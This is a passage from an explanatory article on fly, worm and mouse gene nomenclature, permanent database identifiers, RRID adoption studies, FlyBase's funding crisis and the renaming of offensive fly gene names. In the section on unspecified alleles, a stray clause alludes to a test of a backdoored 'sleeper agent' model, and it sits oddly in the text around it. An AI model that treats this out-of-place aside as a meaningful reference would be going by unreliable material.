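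A fly gene's name and symbol must be inoffensive and unique among FlyBase's official names and symbols. The name should allude to the gene's function, a mutant trait or some other relevant feature.

The first letter of a fly gene's name depends on how geneticists first named the gene, so later discoveries don't require a change. It is lowercase if the gene was named after a recessive trait, as with *white*, and a capital if it was named after a dominant one, as with *Shaker* (*Sh*). A gene first named for its product or function also gets a capital, as with *Superoxide dismutase 1* (*Sod1*), so a capital alone doesn't show that a trait is dominant. A lowercase letter doesn't mean that every allele is recessive, either. The gene *cubitus interruptus* (*ci*) has a dominant allele, *ci<sup>D</sup>*. Capitalization can also be the only difference between two symbols, as with *b* for *black* and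 *B* for *Bar*. The worm rules avoid these complications by not using capitals to mark dominance.

When researchers sequenced the fly genome, they found many genes that nobody had studied, and gave them CG numbers as placeholder symbols. CG stands for "computed gene", though people as well as computers identified these genes. Once someone publishes a more meaningful symbol, it replaces the CG number. FlyBase keeps the number as a synonym, as it did when CG8094 became *Hex-C*.

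Older placeholders describe a general effect. In *l(2)k05007*, for example, the *l* stands for "lethal", the *2* for the second chromosome, and the rest is an arbitrary code. A more informative name can replace these placeholders too, but FlyBase keeps a generic name based on a trait if the first paper to characterize the gene reuses it or the community clearly prefers it.

FlyBase's rules prohibit sequence coordinates, such as 3R:415067, in gene names. FlyBase doesn't give a reason, but coordinates can change when researchers revise the genome sequence, and FlyBase asks authors who cite a coordinate to state which version of the genome they used.

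The rules also discourage names based on a gene's position on the older map of chromosome bands visible under a microscope. FlyBase used to recommend band positions for telling similar genes apart, as in *Act5C*, an actin gene in region 5C, but such names can mislead. FlyBase had named one of the genes for the sugar-attaching enzymes *Ugt36Ba* because it was in region 36B. Readers who knew the international system could easily have taken it for a member of family 36, but it belongs to family 37 and is now called *Ugt37C2*.

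### Characters that already have a meaning

A geneticist writes a fly's genotype as a single line of symbols and punctuation. FlyBase bans certain characters from gene symbols because each has a meaning in that line. If a gene had the symbol *ab;c*, readers would take it for two genes on different chromosomes.

| Banned in a gene symbol | Meaning in a genotype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Separates alleles on the same chromosome | *y<sup>1</sup> w<sup>1</sup>* |
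| ; | Separates different chromosomes | *bw<sup>1</sup>; ey<sup>1</sup>* |
| / | Separates the two chromosomes of a pair | *cn<sup>1</sup>/cn<sup>+</sup>* |
| { } | Enclose a piece of mobile DNA | *P{lacW}* |
| \\ | Separates a species abbreviation from a gene | *Dvir\Dfd*, the *Deformed* gene of *Drosophila virilis* |
| [ ] | Enclose a superscript in plain text | w[a] for *w<sup>a</sup>* |
| < > | Enclose a code for how a stock responds to certain mobile DNA | &lt;P&gt; |
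| \* | Marks something unidentified | *w<sup>\*</sup>* |

Colons and round brackets are allowed only in certain kinds of symbols. A colon appears in the symbols of mitochondrial genes, such as *mt:ND4*. Round brackets can enclose a chromosome number, as in *l(2)k05007*, or the gene that another gene modifies, as in *su(f)*, "suppressor of *forked*". Greek letters are the only non-English letters allowed.

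The fly rules use far more punctuation than the worm rules because a fly genotype can include both the name and the contents of inserted DNA.

### Alleles without laboratory codes

A fly allele's symbol is the gene symbol with a superscript. The laboratory that made or found the allele chooses the superscript, which can be a number or an abbreviation, as in *w<sup>a</sup>* for *white-apricot*. FlyBase prefers superscripts of no more than three characters, and consecutive numbers where possible. *Naming CRISPR alleles* (Knowlton and Smith, 2017) gives examples from several species, which show that an ordinary fly allele has no laboratory code, unlike alleles in some other species.

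| Species | Allele made with a DNA-cutting enzyme | Maker | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | *Apoc2<sup>em1Arem</sup>* | *Arem* is Alan Remaley's laboratory | *em* is a required prefix |
| Worm | *ect-2(xs110)* | *xs* is the prefix of M. Glotzer's laboratory | Not in the name |
| Fly | *e<sup>HDR-CRISPR</sup>* | Not in the name | In the name only because the laboratory chose to include it |

FlyBase has a separate field for the method used to make each allele, so a search for CRISPR alleles doesn't depend on their names.

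Leaving out the laboratory code keeps symbols short and avoids the need for a register of codes. But readers have to look up who made an allele, and laboratories have to avoid each other's numbers. If two fly laboratories both used the number 1 for an allele of the same gene, as mouse laboratories can, one allele would need a new name. Fly geneticists therefore depend on the database for information that mouse and worm geneticists can get from the name and a list of codes.

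The symbols of some engineered genes do include a trace of their maker. When authors describe a construct, a piece of DNA assembled in the laboratory, without naming it, FlyBase makes up a symbol that includes the first author's initial. FlyBase's *Nontraditional alleles* explains *Antp<sup>hs.PZ</sup>* as "*Antp* heat shock construct of Zeng", a version of the gene *Antp* that switches on when the fly is warmed. In *ase<sup>Scer\UAS.cBa</sup>*, the last three characters mean "construct a of Brand", and Brand's next construct would have b in place of a. The initial helps keep symbols distinct, but many authors share each letter, so it cannot identify a maker as a registered code does. The first author also may not be the head of the laboratory that keeps the flies.

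Geneticists could once omit the numeral 1 from the symbol of a gene's first allele, so *sc* could mean either the gene *scute* or its first mutant allele. FlyBase now discourages this because it caused "considerable ambiguity", and recommends writing the allele as *sc<sup>1</sup>*.

An asterisk marks a mutant allele that nobody has identified. A stock with *w<sup>\*</sup>* has some mutation of *white*, which could be *w<sup>1</sup>*, *w<sup>1118</sup>* or any other. When a paper describes flies that lack a working gene but doesn't identify the allele, FlyBase's curators ask the authors which one it was. If they get no answer, they record the result under an allele called "unspecified". FlyBase (2025) warns that each gene has only one such entry, which may combine results from several alleles. Curators do the same for unidentified constructs, and by March 2026 they had created entries for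 2,064 of them. Such an entry would also suit a paper that reports a test on "the sleeper agent" without saying which model it used.

FlyBase bars authors from naming an allele after other parts of the genotype in which it arose, because readers might think the connection was important. The exception is a revertant, an allele that has returned wholly or partly to normal. *D<sup>4rv32</sup>* is the 32nd revertant of the allele *D<sup>4</sup>*, so its symbol includes the parent allele's symbol. The symbol for a repaired mouse allele does the same.

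An allele's symbol can also preserve an old name of its gene. Under FlyBase's earlier rules, if gene *x* turned out to be the same as gene *y*, and *y* was the valid name, allele *z* of *x* became *y<sup>x-z</sup>*. One Bloomington stock has such an allele, *Myc<sup>dm-1</sup>*, where *dm* stands for *diminutive*, an older name for *Myc*. The mouse allele *Tyr<sup>c</sup>* also preserves an old gene symbol.

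### Reading a transgene name

Fly geneticists often add genes to a fly by placing them between the two ends of a transposon, a piece of DNA that can move around the genome. The name of the result has the form

ends{genes=construct}insertion

FlyBase's example of an insertion in the gene *CycE*, with the construct's contents written out, is *P{lacZ<sup>P\T.W</sup> w<sup>+mC</sup> amp<sup>R</sup> ori=lacW}CycE<sup>k05007</sup>*.

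| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *P{ }* | The ends come from a transposon called the P-element |
| *lacZ<sup>P\T.W</sup>* | A bacterial gene that lets researchers stain the cells in which it is active, fused to part of a P-element gene |
| *w<sup>+mC</sup>* | A shortened but working *white* gene, which gives colour to the eyes of a white-eyed fly that has the insertion |
| *amp<sup>R</sup>* | A gene for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin |
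| *ori* | The sequence at which bacteria start to copy the DNA |
| *lacW* | The symbol of the construct |
| *CycE<sup>k05007</sup>* | The particular insertion, identified by the allele it caused |

The part of the name inside the braces is the same for every fly line with this construct, but the part after them varies because the construct can insert in a different place each time. Once the contents have been listed somewhere, an author can write *P{lacW}* for the construct and *P{lacW}CycE<sup>k05007</sup>* for this insertion. Stock lists usually also include the visible marker, as in *P{w<sup>+mC</sup>=lacW}*, so buyers know what the flies should look like.

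The full fly name includes even the parts useful only for growing the DNA in bacteria. A mouse symbol such as Tg(CD8)1Jwg would omit those parts, and the database entry would record them instead.

### One insertion, two names

An insertion that damages a gene creates a new allele of that gene. It is also an aberration, a change in chromosome structure, because it adds DNA to the chromosome. FlyBase names it as both. The allele is *CycE<sup>k05007</sup>*, which geneticists can compare with other alleles of *CycE*. The aberration is *P{lacW}CycE<sup>k05007</sup>*, a longer name that shows the flies also have a working *white* gene and the rest of the construct. FlyBase wants the longer name in stock lists but accepts the shorter one in most other contexts.

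Geneticists first called this insertion *l(2)k05007*, a placeholder name for an unidentified lethal gene. When they found that the insertion had disrupted *CycE*, they kept k05007 as the allele's superscript.

An insertion with no visible effect has only an aberration name. FlyBase prefers to identify it by its position on the band map, so *P{bw<sup>+L</sup>}60B* is in region 60B, and a second, similar insertion there would be labelled 60B-2. The rules discourage map positions in gene names, but positions suit insertions, which may have no other distinguishing feature. If nobody has mapped the insertion, it gets an arbitrary code.

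Other aberrations include missing, inverted and exchanged pieces of chromosome. The deficiencies *Df(3R)by10*, *Df(3R)by62* and *Df(3R)by77* each remove a different stretch of the third chromosome's right arm, and all three stretches include the gene *blistery* (*by*). The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center explains that the numbers are not superscripts because the gene is absent from all three, so they are not different versions of it. *T(2;3)ap<sup>Xa</sup>*, an exchange between the second and third chromosomes, does have a superscript because one of the breaks produced a mutant allele of the gene *apterous*.

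If a gene gets a new name, FlyBase changes the names of any aberrations that include it, but worm geneticists leave the published names of rearranged chromosomes alone.

### Writing out a whole stock

The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center combines all these elements when it describes a stock, as in its example *y<sup>1</sup> w<sup>1118</sup> P{ry<sup>+t7.2</sup>=hsFLP}1; TM3, ry<sup>RK</sup> Sb<sup>1</sup> Ser<sup>1</sup>/TM6B, ry<sup>CB</sup> Tb<sup>1</sup> ca<sup>1</sup>*.

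| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *y<sup>1</sup> w<sup>1118</sup>* | Mutant alleles of *yellow* and *white* on the X chromosome |
| *P{ry<sup>+t7.2</sup>=hsFLP}* | A construct, also on the X, with a working *rosy* gene as its visible marker |
| 1 | The particular insertion of that construct |
| ; | The X chromosome ends here, and the next one listed is the third |
| *TM3, ry<sup>RK</sup> Sb<sup>1</sup> Ser<sup>1</sup>* | One copy of the third chromosome, with mutations in *rosy*, *Stubble* and *Serrate* |
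| / | The other copy follows |
| *TM6B, ry<sup>CB</sup> Tb<sup>1</sup> ca<sup>1</sup>* | The other copy, with mutations in *rosy*, *Tubby* and *claret* |

Geneticists always list the chromosomes in the order X, Y, 2, 3, 4 and leave out those without mutations. The X chromosome's part has no slash because a chromosome that is the same in both copies is written only once. *TM3* and *TM6B* are balancers, rearranged chromosomes used to keep a mutation from being lost or reshuffled over generations. Both balancers here have a faulty *rosy* gene, so the only working copy is the one in the construct.

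The construct's main purpose is to carry a yeast gene for FLP, an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. Bloomington's list of contents omits the gene because it usually includes only the visible markers, so readers have to look up the rest in FlyBase. The symbol *hsFLP* also doesn't specify which variant of the enzyme the construct carries. Fly researchers use at least nine, and under the current rules a newer construct's symbol should specify the variant if its makers know it, as in *P{hs-FLPG5}*. FlyBase kept *P{hsFLP}* because so many people already used it.

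Readers also need some biology to interpret a stock's sex chromosomes. Bloomington writes one stock as *Myc<sup>dm-1</sup>/C(1)DX*, where *C(1)DX* is two X chromosomes joined together. The females have the joined pair and a Y, while the males have the *Myc<sup>dm-1</sup>* chromosome and a Y. Readers have to work this out themselves, because the notation read literally describes flies with three X chromosomes, which rarely survive and are sterile.

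A fly genotype doesn't identify host and donor strains, as a mouse name like B6.129P2-*B2m<sup>tm1Unc</sup>*/Dcr does, and it has no code for the laboratory that bred the stock, so stocks 5905 and 6326 can share the name *w<sup>1118</sup>*. The genotype lists the known mutations in great detail, but someone who needs flies with the same genetic background also needs the stock's number and history.

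## Permanent identifiers, and whether papers use them

Stock numbers let fly researchers distinguish lines that share a name. Databases number genes for a similar reason. A gene can be renamed or gain additional names, and someone reading an old paper still needs to find the right record. WormBase gave every worm gene a number in 2004, and the person who designed the numbers has described the problems that arose without them.

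### One gene, four names

Geneticists named worm genes by class and number, as in *unc-10*, for more than two decades before anyone sequenced the genome, according to *What's in a (gene) name?* (Bradnam, 2026). Keith Bradnam joined WormBase in 2001 as a project manager for its British group.

The genome project produced a second set of names. Sequencers worked through the genome in overlapping pieces, and computer programs predicted where the genes lay on each piece. The first gene predicted on the piece T10A3 became T10A3.1, and its neighbour became T10A3.2. The numbers soon stopped following the order of the genes, because a gene found later between two others took the next free number on that piece. The programs also sometimes predicted two genes where there was only one. Where two pieces overlapped, they could predict the same gene twice and give it unrelated names.

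T10A3.1 turned out to be the same gene as *unc-10*, which was also called *rim-1* and CELE_T10A3.1, so one gene had four names. Researchers also used one name, *twk-18*, for two different genes. Curators had approved only one of these uses, and they made the other a synonym of *unc-58*. The approval system had not prevented the clash, because curators cannot stop a journal from printing an unapproved name.

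### A number without a meaning

Bradnam's solution was an identifier made of the prefix WBGene and eight digits, so *unc-10* is also WBGene00006750. Leading zeros keep all the identifiers the same length, which makes them easier for programs to handle. Bradnam borrowed this format from Ensembl, a genome database with identifiers such as ENSG00000139618. Eight digits allow for 99,999,999 genes, which seemed more than enough for a database whose main species had about 20,000. Five digits would have run out, since the highest number Bradnam could find in WormBase's last release was WBGene00311061, which belongs to a gene of another worm, *Pristionchus pacificus*.

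The digits don't indicate the gene's class, its position or the piece of DNA on which a program first predicted it, so no later discovery can make them wrong. WormBase guarantees that the gene will keep its number through any change to its recorded structure.

Each gene's record also has a history that lists events such as the gene's creation, its merger with another gene, a split or its removal, with a date and a person for each. WormBase's *Gene Name Sanitizer*, a tool for checking lists of genes, includes the example of *aex-4*. Geneticists knew this gene from its mutants before they found its DNA, and the database had one record for the mutant gene and another for the DNA. On 20 October 2008 curators merged the mutant's record, WBGene00000087, into WBGene00006454. Because the history includes the merger, someone who finds the older number in a paper can still trace the gene.

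Names are harder to trace because one name can refer to more than one gene. *ref-1* is the current name of one gene, but before 27 April 2005 it could also mean the gene now named *aly-1*, so a reader has to know when a paper was written to tell which gene it means. B0564.1 is still the sequence name of two genes that share some of their DNA. *WormBase in 2022* therefore recommends that researchers run any list of genes through the tool before analysing it.

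Such checks matter because curators kept revising the database's gene records. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Gene Expression Changes*, a study of infected worms, curators changed the recorded structure of more than 650 genes between November 2005 and March 2009, and in 20% of these cases they removed a gene altogether. The researchers needed to compare new results with their own earlier ones, and found that older publications could refer to genes that were no longer in the database. C03B8.1, for example, had become part of C03B8.3.

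WormBase acknowledges that the numbers are "not a very human-friendly way" to refer to a gene and are prone to copying mistakes. A wrong digit can easily produce the valid number of another gene, whereas a misspelled name often looks wrong. WormBase accepts either the number or the sequence name in publications. Giving a name and a number together is safer than giving either alone, because a reader who finds that the two disagree will know there is an error.

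In WormBase, a protein identifier such as WP:CE05133 stands for one exact sequence. If two genes produce identical proteins, the proteins share an identifier, and if curators correct a sequence, the corrected version gets a new one. A gene's identifier, by contrast, stays the same when the gene's description changes. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of the protein identifier is a checksum, a short code computed from the contents of a file, which changes if any of the weights change.

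### Which half keeps the number

When WormBase curators split one gene into two, their rule is that the original number usually stays with the 5′ gene, the one that comes first in the direction the cell reads the DNA. The other gene gets a new number. This way, curators don't have to decide which half is more important or better known. But an older paper that cites the original number may contain results about the gene that now has the new one.

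WormBase's *WS265 release* describes a batch of such splits. At a few places in the genome, one stretch of DNA produces two very different proteins, which curators had treated as variants of a single gene's product. The gene's description then covered one protein and was missing or wrong for the other. Curators gave the two parts separate numbers at 42 places in *C. elegans* and 47 in a related worm, *C. briggsae*.

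FlyBase handles splits differently. Its identifiers begin with FB and two letters for the type of object, followed by about seven digits, as in FBgn0000490. There are more than twenty types, including FBgn for genes, FBal for alleles and FBst for stocks. Under the rules in FlyBase's *Identifiers*, a gene keeps its number when it is renamed. But if curators split a gene, both resulting genes get new numbers, and the old number becomes a secondary number of both. If they merge two genes, the merged gene gets a new number and keeps both old ones as secondary numbers. FlyBase gives these cases as examples and says that the full rules are complex.

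FlyBase promises that merged and split records will always be traceable through these secondary numbers and through synonyms. Its programmers have also written a function that checks old gene numbers against the current database. FlyBase describes three possible outcomes: the number is current, it has a single replacement, or the gene has split. If the gene has split, researchers have to work out for themselves which of the new genes an old finding concerns.

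The fly rule seems safer than the worm rule. When a fly gene is split, its old number no longer belongs to either gene alone, so a careful reader will notice the problem. A worm number from before a split still looks valid, and only the gene's history shows that it once covered more. But the fly rule makes more numbers obsolete. Even a minor correction, such as merging a well-studied gene with a separately listed fragment, gives the well-studied gene a new number.

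Mouse numbers are simpler, with no padding and no letters for the type of object. The gene *Kit*, for example, is MGI:96677. *Mouse Genome Informatics*, a description of the mouse database, explains that each gene has a stable primary number, and that mergers and other changes of nomenclature produce secondary numbers, which remain searchable. The database also keeps a searchable list of withdrawn symbols and other names from the literature, so a reader who knows only an old name can find the current record without knowing the number.

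### How often readers can identify the animals

A number in a database helps a paper's readers only if they can find it from the paper. In *On the reproducibility of science*, Vasilevsky, Brush and colleagues (2013) tested how often they can. They searched 238 papers from 84 journals for five kinds of research material: organisms, antibodies, cell lines, DNA constructs, and reagents that reduce a gene's activity. For most journals, they used the first five papers that a search returned on one day in January 2013. Curators then judged whether a reader could obtain or re-create each material.

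The test was fairly generous, because curators could follow references to earlier papers, however old, and search databases and suppliers' catalogues. An ordinary strain needed an unambiguous name or number and a source. For a genetically modified strain, the curators wanted everything known about its genotype, including its genetic background.

Readers could identify 927 of the 1,703 materials, or 54%. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share that could *not* be identified, but its results and table both give it as the share that could. Organisms were identifiable more often than materials overall, at 331 of 428, or 77%. The figure was 87% for zebrafish, 80% for flies and 67% for mice. Only 44% of antibodies and 25% of DNA constructs were identifiable.

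The 77% is probably too high for organisms in general. Curators at the zebrafish database contributed 86 of the 238 papers, and zebrafish had one of the highest scores. In neuroscience papers, readers could identify only 30 of 62 organisms. One main assessor judged each paper, a second made spot checks, and Vasilevsky and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria were partly subjective.

83% of modified organisms could be identified, compared with 46% of ordinary ones. One reason is that curators had already created database records for more than half of the modified strains after reading earlier papers about them. Authors who used an ordinary strain often did not say where it came from, so readers cannot tell which substrain or stock was in the experiment.

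Authors often had the missing information. Vasilevsky and colleagues examined 17 papers from one neuroscience laboratory that kept careful records. They could identify 47% of the organisms from the papers and all of them from the laboratory's own notes.

Strict journal guidelines did not seem to make materials easier to identify. In journals with strict requirements, 45% of materials were identifiable, compared with 54% in journals with loose ones. This is weak evidence that strict rules do harm, because the strict group had only 17 papers and authors in the two groups may have used different kinds of material. It suggests, though, that instructions to authors achieve little if nobody enforces them.

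### Research Resource Identifiers

In 2014 a group of journal editors, funders and database specialists began asking authors to identify their materials with Research Resource Identifiers (RRIDs), which are existing catalogue or database numbers with the prefix "RRID:". The zebrafish stock centre's line ZL1, for example, is RRID:ZIRC_ZL1. *The Resource Identification Initiative* (Bandrowski, Brush and colleagues, 2015) describes the pilot, which covered antibodies, organisms, and non-commercial software and databases. Authors looked up their materials on one website, which collected records from the separate databases, and copied a ready-made citation into the methods section. They could decline without affecting their chances of publication.

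The pilot tested whether authors would take part and get the identifiers right, whether materials would become easier to identify, and whether the identifiers would help in finding every study that had used a given material. More than 25 journals joined at the start, and over 300 papers with RRIDs soon followed. Bandrowski and colleagues read the first 100 closely and found that authors were generally accurate. They also report a "dramatic improvement" in how many materials were identifiable, for all three types.

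That comparison favours RRIDs in two ways. The later papers came only from authors who had chosen to supply an RRID, while the earlier papers came from everyone who had published in the same journals. A correct RRID was also enough by itself for a material to count as identifiable. The pilot therefore shows that willing authors can supply RRIDs, but not how much a journal would gain by asking all its authors to do so.

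For organisms, an RRID usually identifies a stock, not a gene or allele. Bandrowski (2022), in *A decade of GigaScience*, warns that authors who take a number from a genetics database may by mistake cite an inserted gene instead of the animal that carries it. A stock-based RRID would distinguish Bloomington's two *w<sup>1118</sup>* lines, but it would not distinguish the flies of stock 6598 before their genetic background changed from those after.

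Authors use RRIDs much more for antibodies than for animals. Bandrowski counted 305,524 antibody RRIDs in 26,352 papers by 2022, and 29,510 organism RRIDs in 8,345 papers. INCF's *One Million RRIDs have been published in papers!* (2025) announced that the total for all types had passed a million. Readers can also search for RRIDs more easily now, and Europe PMC's *From text to traceability* (2026) explains how to find papers by RRID in its archive of biomedical literature.

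Most citations of mice and antibodies still lack a Research Resource Identifier (RRID). Piekniewska, Roelandse and colleagues (2025), in *Do organisms need an impact factor?*, estimate that the RRID system picks up at best about half of these citations, and more often around 10%. Of the 5,294 biomedical journals indexed in PubMed, more than 1,000 allow RRIDs but only about 100 enforce them.

### What happened at five stock centres

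Piekniewska and colleagues also made the most recent measurement of whether RRIDs change how authors cite their materials. They examined 3,208 papers from 2011 to 2022 that mentioned one of five US stock centres. They counted a citation as findable if it gave an RRID, a catalogue number or a full official name, but not if it gave only a nickname, such as "Spry2f/f" for a mouse.

| Centre | Supplies | Findable citations in an early three-year period | Findable citations, 2020–2022 |
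|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant Mouse Resource and Research Center | Mice | 59% of 81 | 88% of 1,325 |
| Zebrafish International Resource Center | Zebrafish | 33% of 36 | 75% of 228 |
| Nonhuman Primate Reagent Resource | Antibodies | 49% of 79 | 61% of 247 |
| National Xenopus Resource | Frogs | 25% of 12 | 58% of 67 |
| Ambystoma Genetic Stock Center | Salamanders | 0% of 37 | 35% of 65 |

The rise was statistically significant everywhere except at the primate centre. The abstract describes a general shift from about 50% to about 85%, but only the mouse centre ended that high.

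It is hard to say how much of the improvement RRIDs caused, because all five centres took part in the scheme and there was no proper control group. The zebrafish centre was the closest to a control because it never displayed RRIDs on its website, but its findable share still rose by 42 percentage points, more than the mouse centre's. Zebrafish researchers had used permanent database numbers since 1996, and authors in many fields were getting used to them. Some of the improvement at the other centres would probably have happened without RRIDs.

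Some evidence from the primate centre points the other way. Journals began asking for RRIDs in 2014, but authors hardly used them for this centre's antibodies until it registered them all in 2020 and began promoting the identifiers. Use then rose quickly. Piekniewska and colleagues conclude that requests from journals and stock centres together work better than requests from journals alone. This is plausible because an author who orders an animal sees its number on the order page, long before a journal asks for it. Several of these researchers work for SciCrunch, the company that runs the RRID website, so they have an interest in the scheme's success.

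The sample also leaves out the worst cases, because it includes only papers that mention a stock centre, and most papers don't. Piekniewska and colleagues estimate that there are about 400,000 zebrafish papers, of which 527 in this period mention the main US centre. Many laboratories get their animals from colleagues instead. One researcher had been breeding a mouse colony without allowing for genetic drift, from founders that a neighbouring laboratory had bought more than ten years earlier. The team contacted 40 authors who had used nicknames, and about half supplied the missing information. The others did not reply, or said that the person who knew had left.

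### Findable materials and repeatable experiments

These studies show that identifiers help readers find out what the authors used, but none of the studies repeated an experiment. Readers need this information to repeat the work, but having it does not make the result more likely to be confirmed if they do. Bandrowski makes much the same distinction, writing that RRIDs make the literature more reproducible "at least as far as the ability to repeat the experiment is concerned".

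Whether papers use identifiers matters in practice. Bandrowski cites Errington and colleagues, who tried to repeat published cancer experiments and had to contact the original authors about every paper. Commercial names are a poor substitute for identifiers because they can outlast the companies that own them. Another company bought the antibody maker Chemicon in 2006, and authors were still citing Chemicon in hundreds of papers well over a decade later.

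The best evidence that identifiers improve the experiments themselves concerns cell lines, some of which are contaminated or mislabeled. An author who looks up a cell line's RRID also sees any warning about it. Bandrowski reports that Babic and colleagues found problematic cell lines were 66% less common in about 500 papers with RRIDs than in the literature without them. The warnings may have led some authors to avoid bad cell lines, but the comparison does not rule out that authors who supply RRIDs are more careful in choosing cells anyway.

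To look for a wider effect, Piekniewska and colleagues used software that scores how well a paper's methods section follows reporting guidelines. After 2016, when the mouse centre adopted RRIDs, papers that used its mice scored significantly higher than the average biomedical paper. Papers from the other centres showed no such change. The score depends partly on whether materials are identifiable, and it doesn't measure whether the result can be reproduced.

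They also suggest that RRIDs could prevent about $3 billion a year of research spending from being wasted. The estimate is based on an earlier one, that waste connected with unidentifiable materials costs $10.8 billion a year, and assumes that RRIDs would make about 30% more materials findable. As they acknowledge, the calculation treats poor identification as the only reason a study cannot be reproduced, so the $3 billion is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

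A correct identifier can also lead to the wrong material. *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research* points out that different batches of an antibody share an RRID even if they perform differently, and that one antibody sold by several companies can have several RRIDs. Similarly, the RRID for a repository's mice leads a buyer to the same mice whether or not their DNA matches their official name.

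### When the keeper of the register runs out of money

Permanent identifiers need someone to maintain them. WormBase published its 298th and last release in July 2025, and most of its data are moving to the Alliance of Genome Resources in a planned handover. The identifiers have kept their numbers and gained a prefix that shows which database they came from, so *unc-10* is WB:WBGene00006750 in the Alliance's database. Tim Schedl still looks after worm gene names there. Bradnam does not know whether the Alliance will continue the series or eventually add another layer of identifiers.

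FlyBase had less warning. The US National Human Genome Research Institute had funded it since 1992 through a grant to Harvard University, last renewed until January 2029. In May 2025 the government cancelled the grant along with more than $2 billion of Harvard's other federal funding, and Harvard laid off some of the FlyBase team. According to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*, an appeal to fly researchers raised about $150,000 for the US teams. Together with money raised in Britain, this was enough to keep the remaining staff for at least a year. FlyBase had already planned to join the Alliance and tried to speed up the move, which its leaders expected to take two to three years.

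In March 2026, FlyBase reported that its US teams had their federal funding back. The curators at the University of Cambridge, who enter most of the new genetic and phenotypic data from papers, did not, because the US government had stopped paying foreign partners through American grants. FlyBase published another release in June 2026, but in July the Cambridge group was still asking laboratories for $250 a year for each person working on flies. FlyBase warned that without regular contributions the database "will become frozen in its current state".

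The existing FBgn numbers would still work in a frozen database, as long as someone kept a copy online. But nobody would record new mergers and splits or link the names in new papers to the right genes, so the database would become less accurate each year. Laboratory codes for mice are less vulnerable, as the closure of ILAR showed.

*Sustainability during instability* (Imker, 2025) reports similar worries from interviews about nine long-running biological databases that had received US federal money. Participants expected a shutdown to make data harder to obtain and to scatter the specialists who understood the data. These are predictions by people with a stake in the databases, but some had already lost funding or had to divert effort to seeking more.

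Such databases still receive public money. Allueva y Álava (2026) reports in *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources* that in October 2026 the Commission funded three: GENCODE, which annotates the human and mouse genomes; UniProt, a protein database; and Europe PMC. None of them is a register of official gene or strain names.

A Californian nonprofit owns RRIDs and lets anyone reuse them for free. The RRID website keeps records of discontinued resources, with a notice that they are no longer in service. But the scheme still relies on stock centres and databases to issue most of its numbers for organisms. The stock centres rely on grants, and to renew those grants they need to show how many papers used their animals. Piekniewska and colleagues found that a curator needed about ten seconds at most to trace a citation with an RRID, and about three minutes to look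 up a nickname, often without success.

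## Changing a name that is already in use

A permanent number lets a database rename a gene without losing its record. But people who work on the gene still have to learn the new name, and published papers keep the old one. Geneticists have recently faced this problem with fly gene names that some people find offensive and with human gene symbols that spreadsheets turn into dates.

### Offensive names for fly genes

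In 2022 the Fly Board, which represents researchers who work on fruit flies, set up a committee to look for potentially offensive gene names and advise FlyBase on them. The committee found few, all of which referred, or could seem to refer, to ethnicity or disability. It recommended new names for 42 genes, according to the Fly Board's *Minutes from the 2024 North American Drosophila Board of Directors Meeting* (2024). Geneticists know 25 of the 42 only from mutations, which makes these genes "basically extinct". The board approved the final report in March 2024, and FlyBase dates it 14 July 2024.

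The report, which FlyBase has published, matches the remedy to the gene's situation.

| Situation | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fly gene has a clear human counterpart | Rename it to match the human gene | *dunce* becomes *Phosphodiesterase 4* |
| It has no clear counterpart, or human gene names echo the fly name so closely that a new one would disrupt the literature | Choose a name related to the old one | *Krüppel* becomes *Kr transcription factor* |
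| Nobody has matched the gene to a DNA sequence | Use the symbol as the name | *midget* becomes *mgt* |
| People disagree about whether the name is offensive | Keep the name and mention the controversy in the database | *Deformed* |

Flies with a mutation in *dunce* do badly at tasks such as learning to avoid an odour paired with an electric shock. The gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule. The new name describes the enzyme and shows the link to the human gene, which were reasons to adopt it apart from any objection to the old name. The committee wanted the symbols of commonly used alleles to keep a trace of the old name, so *dnc<sup>1</sup>* becomes *Pde4<sup>dnc-1</sup>*, following the same pattern as the mouse allele *Tyr<sup>c</sup>*.

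*Krüppel* is German for "cripple" and refers to the shortened bodies of mutant larvae. The gene encodes a transcription factor, a protein that controls the activity of other genes. The symbol *Kr* stays the same, so every genotype that contains it is still correct. The committee wanted to take the old names out of the database's name fields so that FlyBase and fly researchers would not appear to endorse them. It was not trying to erase the word, and anyone who knows the gene's history will still know what *Kr* stood for.

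Renaming *midget* causes almost no disruption. For most genes in that group, no laboratory still has flies with the mutation, and the old maps are too rough to show which sequenced gene was responsible. The change also achieves little, since only historians are likely to come across the name.

### Why *gypsy* went to a wider body

The committee did not rename the transposon *gypsy*. Geneticists first identified it in flies, but *gypsy* and similar transposons occur in many species. If only FlyBase renamed it, fly papers would use one name for the family and papers on other species would use another. The committee proposed referring the question to a broadly representative body and recommended that it consider the name *mdg4*. Kevin Cook of the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center, who presented the report to the board, hoped to enlist the Genetics Society of America.

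FlyBase has kept *gypsy* but added a comment that many people consider the name pejorative, and it lists *mdg4* as the best synonym for anyone who wants to avoid it. FlyBase's *Natural Transposon* (2026) entry for a related element, *gypsy4*, has the same comment, with *mdg4-4* as the synonym. A new name would also affect the names of individual mutations, because when a *gypsy* element inserts itself into a gene and damages it, FlyBase names the insertion after both, as in *gypsy{}ct<sup>MR2</sup>*.

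### What FlyBase has changed so far

By June 2026, FlyBase had renamed both *dunce* and *Krüppel* and explained why in each gene's record. *dunce* is now *Pde4*, but its record keeps the number FBgn0000479 and lists *dnc* and *dunce* as synonyms. Related names have changed too, and FlyBase (2026) now lists "Kruppel homolog 1" as a synonym for another gene, *Kr-h1*.

The old names are still in use, even within the database. In FlyBase's record for the allele *Pde4<sup>dnc-1</sup>*, the standardised entries use the new symbol, but the curators' descriptions of the flies' behaviour still use *dnc<sup>1</sup>*. FlyBase also lists five papers from 2025 and one from 2026 that use *dnc*, though some may have been written before the change. The Interactive Fly, a separate online guide, still has the old name on its *dunce* page, but the page also gives the FlyBase number, so readers can easily find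 the current record.

### The case for and against new names

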